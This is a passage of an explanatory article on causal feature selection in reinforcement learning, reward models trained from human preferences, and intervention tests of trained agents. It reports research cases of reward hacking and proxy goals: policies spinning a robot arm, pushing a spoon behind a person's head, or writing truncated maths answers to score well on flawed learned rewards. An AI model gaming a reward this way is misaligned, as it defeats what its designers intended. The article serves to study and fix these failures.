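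The procedure can reject a correlation only if it changes somewhere in training. Suppose the agent in the T-shaped maze sees the pill, the floor and a lamp. In environment 1, the pill is on the left half the time, and the floor matches it in 90% of mazes, with grass for left and sand for right. In environment 2, the pill is on the left in 80% of mazes and the floor is random. In both, the lamp always hangs over the arm with the pill. The probability that turning left earns the pill is then:

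| Information used | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Floor is grass | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Floor is sand | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Pill is on the left | 1 | 1 |
| Lamp is on the left | 1 | 1 |

The lamp passes the test, but the floor fails it. Without the lamp, the procedure would correctly select the pill. With it, the pill and the lamp each pass on their own, so no variable belongs to every passing subset and the strict procedure selects nothing. A looser method that accepts any stable predictor could select the lamp. A third environment with the lamp in random places would help, but more mazes from these two environments would not.

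The strict procedure also assumes linear relationships, and the number of subsets doubles with each extra variable. Zhang and colleagues tested it on a system with three variables, where the third was a noisy copy of the second's previous value. After training on three environments, the procedure dropped the third variable. When new environments set that variable to arbitrary values, a predictor using all three variables made large errors, while one using the selected two was unaffected.

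For images and nonlinear problems, a neural network that compresses each observation replaces the search. A classifier learns to identify each observation's environment from the compressed version, and the network learns to prevent this while still predicting rewards and future observations. The method was tested on a task where a cart has to swing a pole upright. The extra inputs were copies of the state, multiplied by 1 in one training environment, by 2 in the other and by 3 in the test. Noise was added to the true state, which made an agent more likely to rely on the copies. Performance dropped much less from training to test than it did for an ordinary agent trained on both environments. But this version lacks the strict procedure's guarantee and, like that procedure, needs at least two environments.

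### Testing each arrow in the dynamics

Causal dynamics learning can work with a single environment. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, illustrate it with a robot in a room with two doors and a clock. The method takes recorded transitions, each consisting of the current variables, the action and the next values. For every pair of variables, it tests whether variable i helps to predict the next value of variable j when the action and all the other variables are already known:

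CMI(i → j) = average of log [ p(s′ⱼ | s, a) / p(s′ⱼ | s without sᵢ, a) ]

If the conditional mutual information (CMI) exceeds a chosen threshold, the method draws an arrow from i to j. A similar test determines which variables the action affects.

Suppose an obstacle blocks a door half the time, and a push opens the door with probability 0.9 when the way is clear and 0.1 when it is blocked. Without information about the obstacle, the best prediction is 0.5. The obstacle's score is the average log ratio of the predictions made with and without it, which is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits, so the obstacle gets an arrow to the door. Omitting the clock does not change the prediction, so the clock's score is zero.

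The finished graph divides the variables into three groups:

- Controllable variables are those the action can change, directly or through other variables. The doors are controllable.
- Action-relevant variables are outside the agent's control but influence controllable ones, like an obstacle that can block a door.
- Action-irrelevant variables are all the rest, including the clock.

The policy receives the first two groups. The method assumes that the agent observes the full state and that no variable affects another within the same time step. It also works poorly with redundant inputs. If the inputs include both a robot arm's joint angles and the position of its hand, which the angles determine, omitting either one makes no difference, so the test may indicate that neither matters.

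In a simulated task with a robot arm, the graph correctly included or omitted 90.2% of the 552 possible arrows, leaving about 54 errors. Despite these errors, predictions of the other variables based on the graph stayed about as accurate when the experimenters moved irrelevant objects to unfamiliar positions. In some of the more complex environments, the accuracy of models that used every variable fell by 60–90%.

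The selection deliberately ignores the reward so that the same variables can serve many tasks. Wang, Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that it fails if, for example, the robot earns a reward for opening a door only when the clock shows 1 pm, but they expect such tasks to be uncommon.

*Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a more everyday example. A self-driving car cannot change a traffic light, and the light does not alter how the brakes affect the car's speed. Causal dynamics learning would therefore hide the light from the car, and the car could not obey it.

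Their refinement, causal bisimulation modelling, also applies the same kind of test to arrows into the reward. It keeps the variables that affect the reward and everything that influences those variables. In principle, these are the same causal ancestors that Zhang and colleagues look for. The method now includes the traffic light and drops controllable objects that are irrelevant to the task. The graph of the dynamics can be reused when the task changes.

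This test relies on exceptions to a correlation within the data, rather than on differences between environments as invariant prediction does. If the floor in the T-shaped maze matches the pill 90% of the time, the other 10% of mazes are enough for the test to draw an arrow to the reward from the pill and not from the floor. If the two always match, each is redundant given the other, and the test may drop both.

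The refined model also scores possible next values instead of calculating one directly, which works better for abrupt changes, such as a block that moves only when the robot touches it. In an environment with several blocks, this raised the accuracy of the arrows from 87.5% to 90.5%. The share of variables correctly kept or dropped for the task of picking up a block rose much more, from 53.2% to 95.7%. Small errors in the graph can have large effects on the selection because one false arrow can bring in a variable and all its causes. The experimenters supplied the true arrows into the reward for this comparison, so it tests only the dynamics.

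One test of the complete method replaced every task-irrelevant variable with random noise after training. The policy's success rate stayed about the same. A policy that used the variables from causal dynamics learning did worse, because those variables included irrelevant blocks that the robot could move.

Even selecting the reward's ancestors perfectly would not solve the CoinRun problem. The character's position and the walls affect whether the character touches the coin, so they must stay in the input along with the coin. An agent that receives all of them can still learn to run to the right-hand end. Removing irrelevant variables from the input therefore does not prevent a policy from using the relevant ones to pursue a proxy goal.

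### Overriding the agent's actions

The tests so far rely on passive data about the variables, so a hidden confounder can mislead them, such as a signal that influences both the agent's actions and one of its sensors. Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, avoid this with interventional boundary discovery, which sets the actions at random and checks which observations respond:

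1. Run 80 episodes of 200 steps under a simple policy with smooth, wave-like actions. Run another 80 from the same distribution of starting states, but replace every action with a random one.
2. For each variable in each episode, calculate the average size of its change over 1, 5 and 10 steps.
3. Test whether these averages differ between the two sets of episodes, with a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%.
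4. Give the policy only the variables that responded.

The test takes 32,000 steps and two to three minutes on one processor core. Someone must be able to override the actions safely, which is easy in a simulator and harder on a physical robot. The causal structure must also stay the same during the test. The method assumes that the actions influence each variable either fully or not at all, although in experiments it reliably detected variables in which the actions had a weight of only about 5%.

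The remaining assumption is that an action's effect shows up in the chosen statistic. Liu and colleagues constructed variables whose average level depended on the actions but whose step-to-step changes did not. The standard test detected 0% to 7% of these variables, and adding a comparison of average levels allowed it to detect all of them.

They tested the method on simulated robots by adding up to 100 irrelevant inputs. Some were independent noise, some imitated the statistical properties of real measurements, and others drifted over the episode much as rewards do. The table shows average returns for selected settings, including a common alternative that selects the variables with the most mutual information with the actions:

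| Task and irrelevant inputs | All inputs | Mutual information | Interventional method | True state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, 50 | 12 | 12 | 929 | 925 |
| Cheetah, 50 | 113 | 38 | 479 | 472 |
| Walker, 50 | 902 | 129 | 792 | 785 |
| Walker, 100 | 414 | 87 | 842 | 785 |
| Finger, 50 | 365 | 1 | 587 | 775 |
| Hopper, 50 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The paper reports that the method matched an agent that received only the true state in 11 of 12 settings, including Hopper, where both agents failed. Selection was unnecessary for Walker with 50 irrelevant inputs. The same number of irrelevant inputs harmed performance far more in Reacher, because Reacher has only six real variables and Walker has 24.

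In another experiment, a hidden confounder influenced both the actions and 12 irrelevant inputs. Selection by mutual information chose an average of 8.5 of these inputs. Its F1 score, which combines the share of selected variables that are relevant with the share of relevant variables selected, fell from 0.92 to 0.40. The interventional method scored between 0.93 and 0.95 with or without the confounder.

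Missing variables are a more likely cause of a rival method's low return in Reacher than the irrelevant variables Liu and colleagues blame. The rival selected six variables, two of them irrelevant, and its return was only 28. Reacher has exactly six real variables, so the rival must also have missed two of them. Liu and colleagues' own method selected about one irrelevant variable when there were 100 to choose from, but it missed no real ones and earned 907.

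The larger limitation is that the method selects what the agent can influence, which may not be what it needs to know. Their benchmark cannot reveal the difference, because every real variable responds to the actions and every irrelevant one does not. For a self-driving car, the methods would ideally make these choices:

| Variable | Causal dynamics learning | Causal bisimulation modelling | Interventional method |
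|---|---|---|---|
| The car's speed | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Ice on the road, which alters braking | Keep | Keep | Drop |
| Traffic light | Drop | Keep | Drop |
| Volume of the car's radio, if the agent controls it | Keep | Drop | Keep |
| Shape of the clouds | Drop | Drop | Drop |

The choice can also depend on how the designers describe the situation. In Reacher, the inputs give the target's position as a distance from the arm's fingertip, which changes when the arm moves. If the inputs gave the target's coordinates instead, the interventional method would hide them, and the agent would have no information about where to move the arm.

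### Acting to break a correlation

Random actions sometimes cannot separate two variables. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (Volodin, Wichers and Nixon, 2020) gives the example of someone who always hears a rooster before sunrise. That person has to go somewhere without roosters to find out that the rooster does not make the sun rise. The paper's method rewards an agent for seeking out this kind of evidence.

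In their gridworld, the agent loses health over time and regains it by eating food. It can also collect keys and use them to open chests. In one layout it has to collect a key before it can reach the food, so it usually has a key when its health goes up. Its view of the food is noisy, and a linear model fitted to its rollouts wrongly includes keys as a cause of health. The agent can correct the model by using up the key on a chest and then eating.

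After fitting a causal graph to the existing rollouts, the method trains the agent on one of three special rewards:

- The edge reward tests a single arrow. For the arrow from keys to health, it is the number of keys minus health, so the agent earns most by holding keys while its health is low.
- The node reward encourages the agent to bring one variable to a chosen value while otherwise behaving much as before.
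- The loss reward equals the error in the graph's predictions, so the agent looks for any situation the graph gets wrong.

The new rollouts join the old ones, and the cycle repeats with a new graph. The aim is a graph G that predicts well even for the policy π that makes its prediction error L largest:

G* = arg min_G max_π L_π(G)

When the layout varied at random, random actions were enough to find the correct graph. In the fixed layout, random actions and training on the ordinary reward rarely found it, while the special rewards found it more often. The loss reward worked best there, because the other two depend on choosing the right arrow or variable to test. In a larger environment, the correct graph never emerged without interventions.

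Volodin and colleagues also prove that random actions suffice if some graph predicts the environment perfectly, data is unlimited, and the learner always finds the best fit. With noise, a model may do better overall by relying on a spurious feature that fails only in rarely visited states. If reaching such a state requires choosing correctly between two actions 20 times in a row, a random policy reaches it about once in a million attempts.

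Causal dynamics learning similarly rewards the agent during data collection for transitions that the full model predicts better than the current graph does. In the robot-arm task, this raised the graph's accuracy to only 90.2%, from 89.1% with randomly chosen skills. The benefit of deliberate experiments therefore depends on how hard informative situations are to reach. Volodin and colleagues used hand-designed features and judged their method by its graph, so their results do not show whether a policy trained with the corrected graph would act better.

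### Hidden causes and image inputs

Other hidden causes lie outside the agent's actions. In *DSAP* (AAAI 2026), Wang, Zhao and colleagues study agents that receive a goal along with the state. An unobserved property, such as an object's shape, can affect both the goal and the state, so an agent that has learned to lift cubes may fail with a sphere.

Their method, deconfounded state abstraction for policy learning, learns a causal graph of the dynamics and treats it as a proxy for the hidden property. A network combines the graph with the state to produce a reduced description, which the policy receives together with the graph and the goal. The calculation averages over several sampled graphs, following the pattern of the adjustment formula. The experimenters tested it by changing a cube into a sphere, increasing the friction of a table that the robot had to wipe, and altering the blocks in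 a stacking task. Success rates were as follows:

| Method | Lift | Wipe | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal dynamics learning | 77.6% | 62.7% | 59.9% |
| Causal bisimulation modelling | 81.5% | 69.9% | 65.8% |
| DSAP | 94.6% | 96.9% | 89.9% |
| DSAP with a deliberately wrong graph | 77.4% | 75.6% | 81.3% |

The wrong graph lowered success in every task, so the content of the graph matters. But even with the wrong graph, DSAP did better than the two earlier methods at wiping and stacking, so something else must explain part of its advantage. The causal explanation is also less certain than the results, because averaging over graphs removes confounding only if the graph captures everything relevant about the hidden property. A graph of which variables affect which might not distinguish a cube from a sphere.

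Wang, Zhao and colleagues say the key limitation of their method is that it needs a state already divided into variables, and the other selection methods share this limitation. An image must first go through a network that produces such variables or a compact substitute. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) points out that training a network to predict pixels encourages it to encode anything that helps the prediction, even if it is useless for control. The paper instead groups states by their rewards and by what follows from those states, and this method performed well on image tasks with heavy visual distractions. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) cautions, however, that no automated method of abstraction can be expected to work for every Markov decision process.

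### When to keep a non-causal feature

Keeping only the causes of reward makes sense if the agent can observe them. If an important cause is hidden, one of its effects may be the best available evidence about it. In the barge example, a pilot without a depth gauge should use the moonlight, but the moonlight adds no information if the pilot has an accurate gauge.

Da Costa Cunha and colleagues tested such a case with simulated decisions about medical doses, prices and advertising bids. In the dosing task, the best dose is 1 − U, where U is the patient's hidden sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1. The log also contains Z, a noisy measurement of U that has no effect on the outcome. Across the three tasks, policies that received Z earned an average reward of 0.712, 65% more than the 0.432 earned by policies that did not.

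They present this as a benefit of causal adjustment, but the policies learned to copy the logged actions, so the gain comes from the information in Z and does not show that the method corrected any bias in those actions. Still, a rule that kept only the causes of reward would clearly have discarded the most useful input.

Earlier observations can be evidence in the same way. In another of their tasks, a hidden variable determines which of several options is best throughout a 12-step episode, and each step brings a hint that is right 65% of the time. If the variable's two possible values are equally likely at first, two matching hints raise the probability of the value they indicate to 0.65² / (0.65² + 0.35²), or about 0.78. An agent that combined the hints succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 86.7% for one that did not. The old hints do not affect the reward, but without them the agent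 would be less sure which option is best. But to learn how to combine the hints, the agent needed the hidden variable's true value as a label during training.

A non-causal feature is worth keeping if it improves predictions of the reward or later states beyond what the other inputs provide, and if its relation to the hidden cause will hold wherever the agent has to work. The multiplied copies in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues were misleading because they failed the second condition. In the test, the multiplier changed to a value the agent had never encountered. The copies were more accurate than the noisy state, so an agent that knew the multiplier could have divided by it to get a better measurement.

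Keeping more observations than the theory requires can also help in practice. *From Causal Graphs to Markovian States* (Xu, Maasch and Gan, 2026) presents a procedure that uses a known causal graph to find the smallest set of current and past observations that still has the Markov property and allows optimal decisions. When neural networks received only this set, their performance often did not improve and sometimes got worse. They did better when they received histories of several lengths and learned which parts to use. A version that always kept the minimal set and let the network add to it did at least as well.

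Xu and colleagues conclude that some redundancy helps neural networks learn. But redundant history also allowed driving policies trained by behavioral cloning to copy the previous action instead of responding to the traffic light. A designer who keeps extra inputs to help learning therefore still has to find out which of them the trained policy relies on.

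## Learned rewards that credit the wrong feature

For many tasks, such as writing a helpful answer to a question, nobody can write down a correct reward function. Developers instead ask people to compare pairs of outputs, then train a network called a reward model to predict which output people prefer. They then train the policy to earn high scores from the reward model. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a standard way to train the language models behind chatbots. If the reward model relies on a spurious feature, the policy learns to produce that feature, even if the designers chose the policy's own inputs carefully.

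### Fitting a reward to comparisons

A reward model gives a score r(x, y) to each answer y to a question x. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(Δ), where Δ is the score of the answer people chose minus the score of the one they rejected.

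The labels record which answer people chose but not why. If correct explanations tend to be longer, a reward model can lower its loss by rewarding length. It can also do so by rewarding bullet points or agreement with the user when these accompany better answers. Hurried raters may also prefer long answers because they are long, in which case length does cause the labels, even though the designers don't want to reward it.

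Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, draw the causal graph of an ordinary reward model with two paths:

- question and answer → relevant factors → predicted reward
- question and answer → irrelevant factors → predicted reward

For a solution to a maths problem, correctness is a relevant factor and length is an irrelevant one. The true reward depends only on the relevant factors, so the aim is to stop irrelevant factors from influencing the predicted reward.

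### Accurate reward models that produced bad policies

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied the problem systematically with simulated robots. In Reacher, an arm moves to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. The experimenters produced runs of varying quality by adding random actions to an expert policy, and used the true reward to label which run in each pair was better. They then trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons per task:

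| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The policies had learned to score well on the learned reward. In Reacher, that reward gave an average of 45.0 to the policy trained on it and only 3.4 to the far better policy trained on the true reward.

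The Reacher policy folded the arm and spun it very fast. In the comparisons, high joint speed was correlated with slightly higher reward, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. That did little harm while speeds stayed in the usual range, but the policy could raise the speed far beyond it. Training a policy on a learned reward resembles an intervention, because the policy sets the feature regardless of what accompanied it in the comparisons.

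In nearly all the Feeding runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to use the signed distance between spoon and mouth, which becomes negative once the spoon has passed the mouth. Its reward therefore kept rising as the spoon moved behind the person's head.

Tien and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons, the network size, the inputs and the label errors. Removing irrelevant inputs greatly improved performance on Reacher but not on Feeding, where the reward model misused a relevant input. Label errors led to much worse policies even though test accuracy stayed high. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5%. In Itch Scratching, no combination of more comparisons, a larger network, perfect labels and cleaner inputs produced a policy that could scratch. Performance improved sharply only when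 they added an input recording whether the robot had just scratched successfully.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this failure "reward confusion", meaning causal confusion in reward learning. In the CoinRun case, by contrast, the reward was correct throughout and only the policy's goal was wrong.

### Editing one attribute at a time

Crome, a method from Google DeepMind, adds comparisons in which the usual correlations fail. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, start from about 60,000 pairs of answers, each with a label for the preferred one, and proceed as follows:

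1. A language model lists the attributes that make an answer to the question good, such as accuracy and completeness.
2. It rewrites answers along one attribute at a time, making a rejected answer better or a chosen answer worse, with as few other changes as possible. Each rewrite forms a new pair with its original, and the better version counts as preferred.
3. The program also takes pairs of answers, both original and edited, attaches an unrelated question to them and labels them a tie.
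4. An ordinary reward model scores the new pairs, and the program discards those it already gets right with confidence. The final training set is about 3.5 times the size of the original.

For ties, the loss is −½ log σ(Δ) − ½ log σ(−Δ), which is smallest when the two scores are equal.

One question in their data asks for a table of two causes of global warming, and the chosen answer explains that greenhouse gases trap heat. Suppose an edit changes this to the false claim that they let in more sunlight, leaving the length unchanged. Suppose also that the score is simply a × accuracy + b × length, where each feature is 1 or 0, and that in the original pair the better answer is accurate and long while the worse one is neither. The losses for three choices of weights are:

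| Weights | Original pair (Δ = a + b) | Edited pair (Δ = a) | Tie between a long and a short answer (Δ = b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0, b = 2 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 1.13 |
| a = 1, b = 1 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| a = 2, b = 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.69 |

The original pair cannot distinguish the three reward models. The edited pair pushes the weight for accuracy up but does not directly affect the weight for length. The tie pushes the weight for length towards zero.

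### When the edit changes something else

A language model asked to change one attribute of a text rarely changes only that attribute. Srivastava and colleagues cite earlier evidence that such edits also do things like make the text more formal or remove its HTML tags. Suppose the language model makes the global warming answer less accurate by replacing its explanation with a short false claim. The edited answer is also shorter, so Δ is a + b again and the pair adds no information beyond the original pair.

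The ties with unrelated questions are meant to solve this problem. If the same two answers appear under a question about poaching eggs, neither is useful, but they still differ in length. Labelling them a tie pushes b towards zero, even if nobody knows that the editor accidentally changed the length.

This works in the example because b is the same for every question. A neural network could instead learn to give points for length only when the answer is on topic, which would satisfy every tie. Srivastava and colleagues nearly concede this when they write that the ties teach the model to reward bullet points only if the content is relevant, which is weaker than teaching it to ignore bullet points. Their theoretical guarantee does not help here, because it assumes that editing a relevant attribute leaves all the spurious ones unchanged.

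They also tried ties on the original question, which they made by rewriting the worse answer to match the content of the better one while keeping its own style. These ties address the gap directly, but the rewritten content never matches perfectly. This version did best on reWordBench, a test of robustness to superficial changes, while the version with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. The version with edited pairs but no ties did worse than every version with ties.

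### What Crome achieved

The main comparison used reward models built on Gemma-2-9B, a small open language model. RRM is an earlier method that adds answers to other questions as extra training material. The table gives accuracies for the version of each reward model that reads both answers together and picks one:

| Reward model | Held-out pairs from the training source | RewardBench | reWordBench |
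|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.55% | 81.22% | 59.97% |
| RRM | 75.20% | 82.54% | 64.68% |
| Crome | 74.02% | 87.84% | 72.71% |

Crome scored lowest on held-out pairs from the training source, because a spurious correlation still helps there. Its gain over RRM was smaller for Bradley–Terry models (85.46% versus 83.46% on RewardBench), and it did worse than RRM on that benchmark's difficult chat questions.

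The quality of the editor matters too. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with the weaker Gemma-3-27B as the editor, Crome's score on reWordBench fell to 67.90%, and its lead over RRM shrank from 8.0 points to 3.2. They still present this as a sign that Crome's strength comes from its causal method.

The Crome paper tested its reward model with best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one, rather than by training a policy on the reward. With N = 32, GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick in 45% of cases and RRM's in 22%, and the rest were ties. On harmful requests, Crome's picks complied less often than those of the other reward models, but the rate still rose from 32.2% at N = 2 to 39.4% at N = 32. For the ordinary reward model it rose from 32.8% to 42.1%. Choosing from more answers therefore made the picks less safe with either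 reward model, though the decline was slower with Crome. Best-of-N is a milder test than reinforcement learning because it only chooses among answers the language model already gives, whereas reinforcement learning can push a feature to new extremes, as it did with the spinning arm.

### Splitting the representation

CausalRM, the method of Yang and colleagues, needs no edited answers. A language model turns each question and answer into a list of numbers, and an encoder divides that information between a part meant for relevant factors (128 numbers) and a part meant for irrelevant ones (512 numbers). Four pressures shape the split:

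- The reward depends only on the relevant part, and must predict people's choices.
- An adversary learns to predict people's choices from the irrelevant part, while the encoder learns to make this impossible.
- The two parts together must allow a decoder to reconstruct the original numbers, so information cannot simply vanish.
- A penalty on each part discourages it from carrying more information than it needs.

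These pressures separate what predicts the labels from what does not, which is not the same as separating causal features from spurious ones. If length predicts people's choices, the adversary pushes it out of the irrelevant part and towards the part that sets the reward. Only the information penalty counteracts this, and only if length adds little to what the relevant factors already predict.

CausalRM nevertheless did well with a planted cue. The experimenters added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data, then to 30% of both in the test. CausalRM's accuracy fell only from 72.3% to 70.6%, while the ordinary reward model's fell from 70.6% to 59.2%. The ordinary model seems to have followed the phrase in almost every pair where only one answer contained it. If the experimenters added the phrase to each test answer independently,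 42% of pairs were of this kind. A model that judged those pairs by the phrase alone would get half of them right, which would lower an accuracy of 70.6% to about 62%.

Yang and colleagues attribute the result to separating causal from non-causal factors, but the phrase strongly predicted the labels, so the objective favored keeping it in the relevant part. Removing the adversary lowered accuracy on this test to 67.3%, while removing both information penalties lowered it to 46.0%, so the penalties may matter more than the adversary.

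Yang and colleagues also trained policies by reinforcement learning. For maths, they compared CausalRM with InfoRM, which compresses the representation without splitting it, and GoalRM, which trains the representation to distinguish good solutions from bad ones:

| Reward model | Reward model's accuracy | Policy's correct answers, familiar benchmarks | Policy's correct answers, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
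| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% | 89.6% |

The reward models' accuracies differ by four points, but the accuracies of the policies trained with them differ by 26 points. The InfoRM policy often wrote truncated solutions without a final answer in the required format, while its predicted reward stayed high. As with the robots, a reward model's accuracy on comparisons poorly predicted how a policy trained with it would behave. GoalRM, which makes no causal split, achieves most of CausalRM's advantage over the ordinary reward model.

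In dialogue, a language model judge rated the CausalRM policy better than the one trained on the ordinary reward in 54.8% of cases and worse in 12.1%. Against GoalRM on new benchmarks, the CausalRM policy was rated better in 31.6% of cases and worse in 17.8%.

### Rewarding answers that reveal the question

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the causes of an answer into the intention behind the question and everything unrelated to it, such as a wordy or flattering style. To measure the intention, its method, CARP, uses a decoder trained to reconstruct a numerical representation of the question from the answer alone. The training data contained 20,000 questions with four answers each. The four answers share the question's intention but differ in style, so the decoder does best by relying on what they share. The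 decoder's reconstruction error, s, is low when an answer reveals what the question was.

The error then enters the reward model's loss for a chosen answer c and a rejected answer d:

−log σ( r(c) − r(d) + k(s(c) − s(d)) )

Here r + ks is fitted to people's choices, so r equals the score an ordinary reward model would learn, minus ks. The method therefore adds a penalty for straying from the question but keeps any reward the ordinary score gives for length.

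On RewardBench, CARP raised the accuracy of a Gemma-2-9B reward model from 83.22% to 86.83%, compared with 85.93% for RRM. These figures can't be compared with Crome's because the training data and averaging differ. With CARP, accuracy on safety questions fell from 89.73% to 88.24%, and in a smaller model from 83.24% to 79.05%. A refusal can look off-topic, so the penalty can lower its score. Lu and colleagues therefore switch the penalty off when the chosen answer has a much higher error than the rejected one. Without an effective cut-off for doing this, the smaller model's safety accuracy was 65.68%.

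The test for length bias used a language model to lengthen each answer and then shorten the lengthened version. Because the same model had written both versions, its general style was less likely to distinguish them. The ordinary reward model favoured one length over the other in about 75% of pairs, while CARP's choices split 48% to 52%. CARP may ignore length, or its new penalty may happen to balance an old preference. Given two long versions, one of which drifted off topic, CARP picked the on-topic version 64.2% of the time and the ordinary model 50.0%.

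Lu and colleagues tested CARP in best-of-8 selection, again without training a policy by reinforcement learning. The responses CARP picked were slightly shorter, and their length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 rose from 48.31% to 49.94%, while the uncorrected rate stayed at 40.99%. The penalty also cannot detect factual errors, because a question can be as easy to infer from a false answer as from a true one.

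### Spurious features that nobody listed

None of the three methods requires a list of spurious features, unlike earlier methods that penalize a named feature such as length. Yang and colleagues tested two of these earlier methods, ODIN and a regularization technique, and gave both information about the planted phrase. Those two methods scored 66.7% and 67.1%, compared with 70.6% for CausalRM. Crome beat RRM on 21 of the 23 kinds of superficial change in reWordBench, including paraphrases and stray punctuation, although Crome's training included no examples made for these changes.

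This is good evidence that the gains extend beyond features the designers named during training. But researchers still chose every feature in the tests, and most were simple changes to wording or layout. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that robustness to very different spurious features is still an open question. Crome also relies on a language model to list the relevant attributes. For the global warming question, the model's list included format, which the paper elsewhere treats as a typical spurious feature. Format did matter there because the user had asked for a table, so a fixed list of relevant attributes would be wrong for some questions.

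Separating relevant from irrelevant factors might not fix the feeding robot's reward model, because the spoon's position is relevant. The model could still give points for moving the spoon behind the person's head. To correct that, someone would have to include comparisons in which the spoon goes too far.

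## How to design an intervention test of a trained agent

Designers still have to test what a trained policy relies on, however carefully they choose levels, inputs, demonstrations and rewards. The DeepMind report that describes the grass-and-sand maze sets out a general procedure for these tests. In it, Déletang and colleagues apply the procedure to six small gridworlds. They treat each agent as a black box, which means the analyst can observe and disturb its behaviour but knows nothing about its training.

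### The procedure

Suppose an analyst receives an agent that finds the pill in every maze of the usual kind. After trying it in a few environments to get ideas, the analyst proceeds as follows:

1. State rival hypotheses. Here, the agent might go to the pill, or it might turn according to the floor.
2. Choose the variables. The maze needs three: the pill's side R, the floor type F and the end of the maze that the agent reaches, T. The analyst should be able to set each one separately. A fourth variable for whether the floor matches the pill would cause trouble, because R and F already determine it.
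3. Draw the causal model. An unobserved cause C, such as the program that generates the mazes, sets both R and F. An arrow from R to T represents one hypothesis, and an arrow from F to T the other.
4. Randomize one feature in a simulator. The analyst generates an ordinary maze, decides at random whether to move the pill to the other side, and leaves everything else alone, including the random seed.
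5. Estimate probabilities from rollouts. For each combination of pill and floor, the analyst counts how often the agent goes left. Déletang and colleagues add one imaginary rollout for each possible outcome, so k left turns in n rollouts give an estimate of (k + 1)/(n + 2).
6. Query the model. The adjustment formula gives the probability of going left if someone sets the pill's side or the floor, and the analyst can check the answer with new rollouts.

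The fourth step is possible because everything that happens in the simulator is a fixed function of the seed ω. If the present state is w and the agent takes action a, the next state is W(w, a, ω). Similar functions give the observation, the agent's memory and its next action. The analyst can therefore make the change at any step of a rollout, not only at the start.

Fixed seeds also save rollouts. If Y₀ and Y₁ are the results of the same level without and with the change, the average difference over M pairs has variance

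[Var(Y₀) + Var(Y₁) − 2 Cov(Y₀, Y₁)] / M

Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of ordinary levels and 70% of altered ones. If the two sets of levels are generated independently, the variance of the difference in success, per pair of levels, is 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.30. If the same seeds generate both sets, and the agent succeeds in an altered level only when it also succeeds in the ordinary version, the covariance is 0.70 − 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.07 and the variance falls to 0.30 − 2 × 0.07 = 0.16. About half as many rollouts then give the same precision.

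Reusing the seed does not guarantee this benefit. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, use simulated epidemics to explain the problem, which also occurs in games. A standard random-number generator produces its numbers in a fixed order. If the agent takes one extra step in the altered maze and that step uses one extra number, every later event, such as a monster's next move, receives a different number than it did in the original maze. Averages over many seeds remain correct, but the two runs of a pair now differ by chance as well as because of the intervention.

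If an intervention changes the order of events, later events can receive different random numbers even when the seed is the same. One remedy is to calculate each random number from the seed and the identity of the event, for example "monster 2, step 14", so the order no longer matters. A placebo intervention, which uses random numbers but changes nothing in the game, can reveal the problem, because any difference in outcome means that the random numbers have shifted.

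### The grass-and-sand maze in full

Only agent B had trained on mazes in which the floor and the pill disagreed. Déletang and colleagues estimated these probabilities from 1,000 rollouts:

| Situation | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pill is on the left: goes left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Pill is on the right: goes right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Analyst puts the pill on the left: goes left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
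| Analyst puts the pill on the right: goes right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| Analyst sets the floor to grass: goes left | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| Analyst sets the floor to sand: goes right | 0.987 | 0.497 |

The figure of 0.536 might suggest that agent A pays some attention to the pill and is often unsure. In fact it averages two very different kinds of maze. When the analyst puts the pill on the left regardless of the floor, the floor still points left in about half of the mazes, and there the agent goes left with probability 0.996, as before. If x is the probability that it goes left when the floor points right, then

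0.536 = ½ × 0.996 + ½ × x

which gives x = 0.076. Agent A goes to the pill only about 8% of the time when the floor and the pill disagree.

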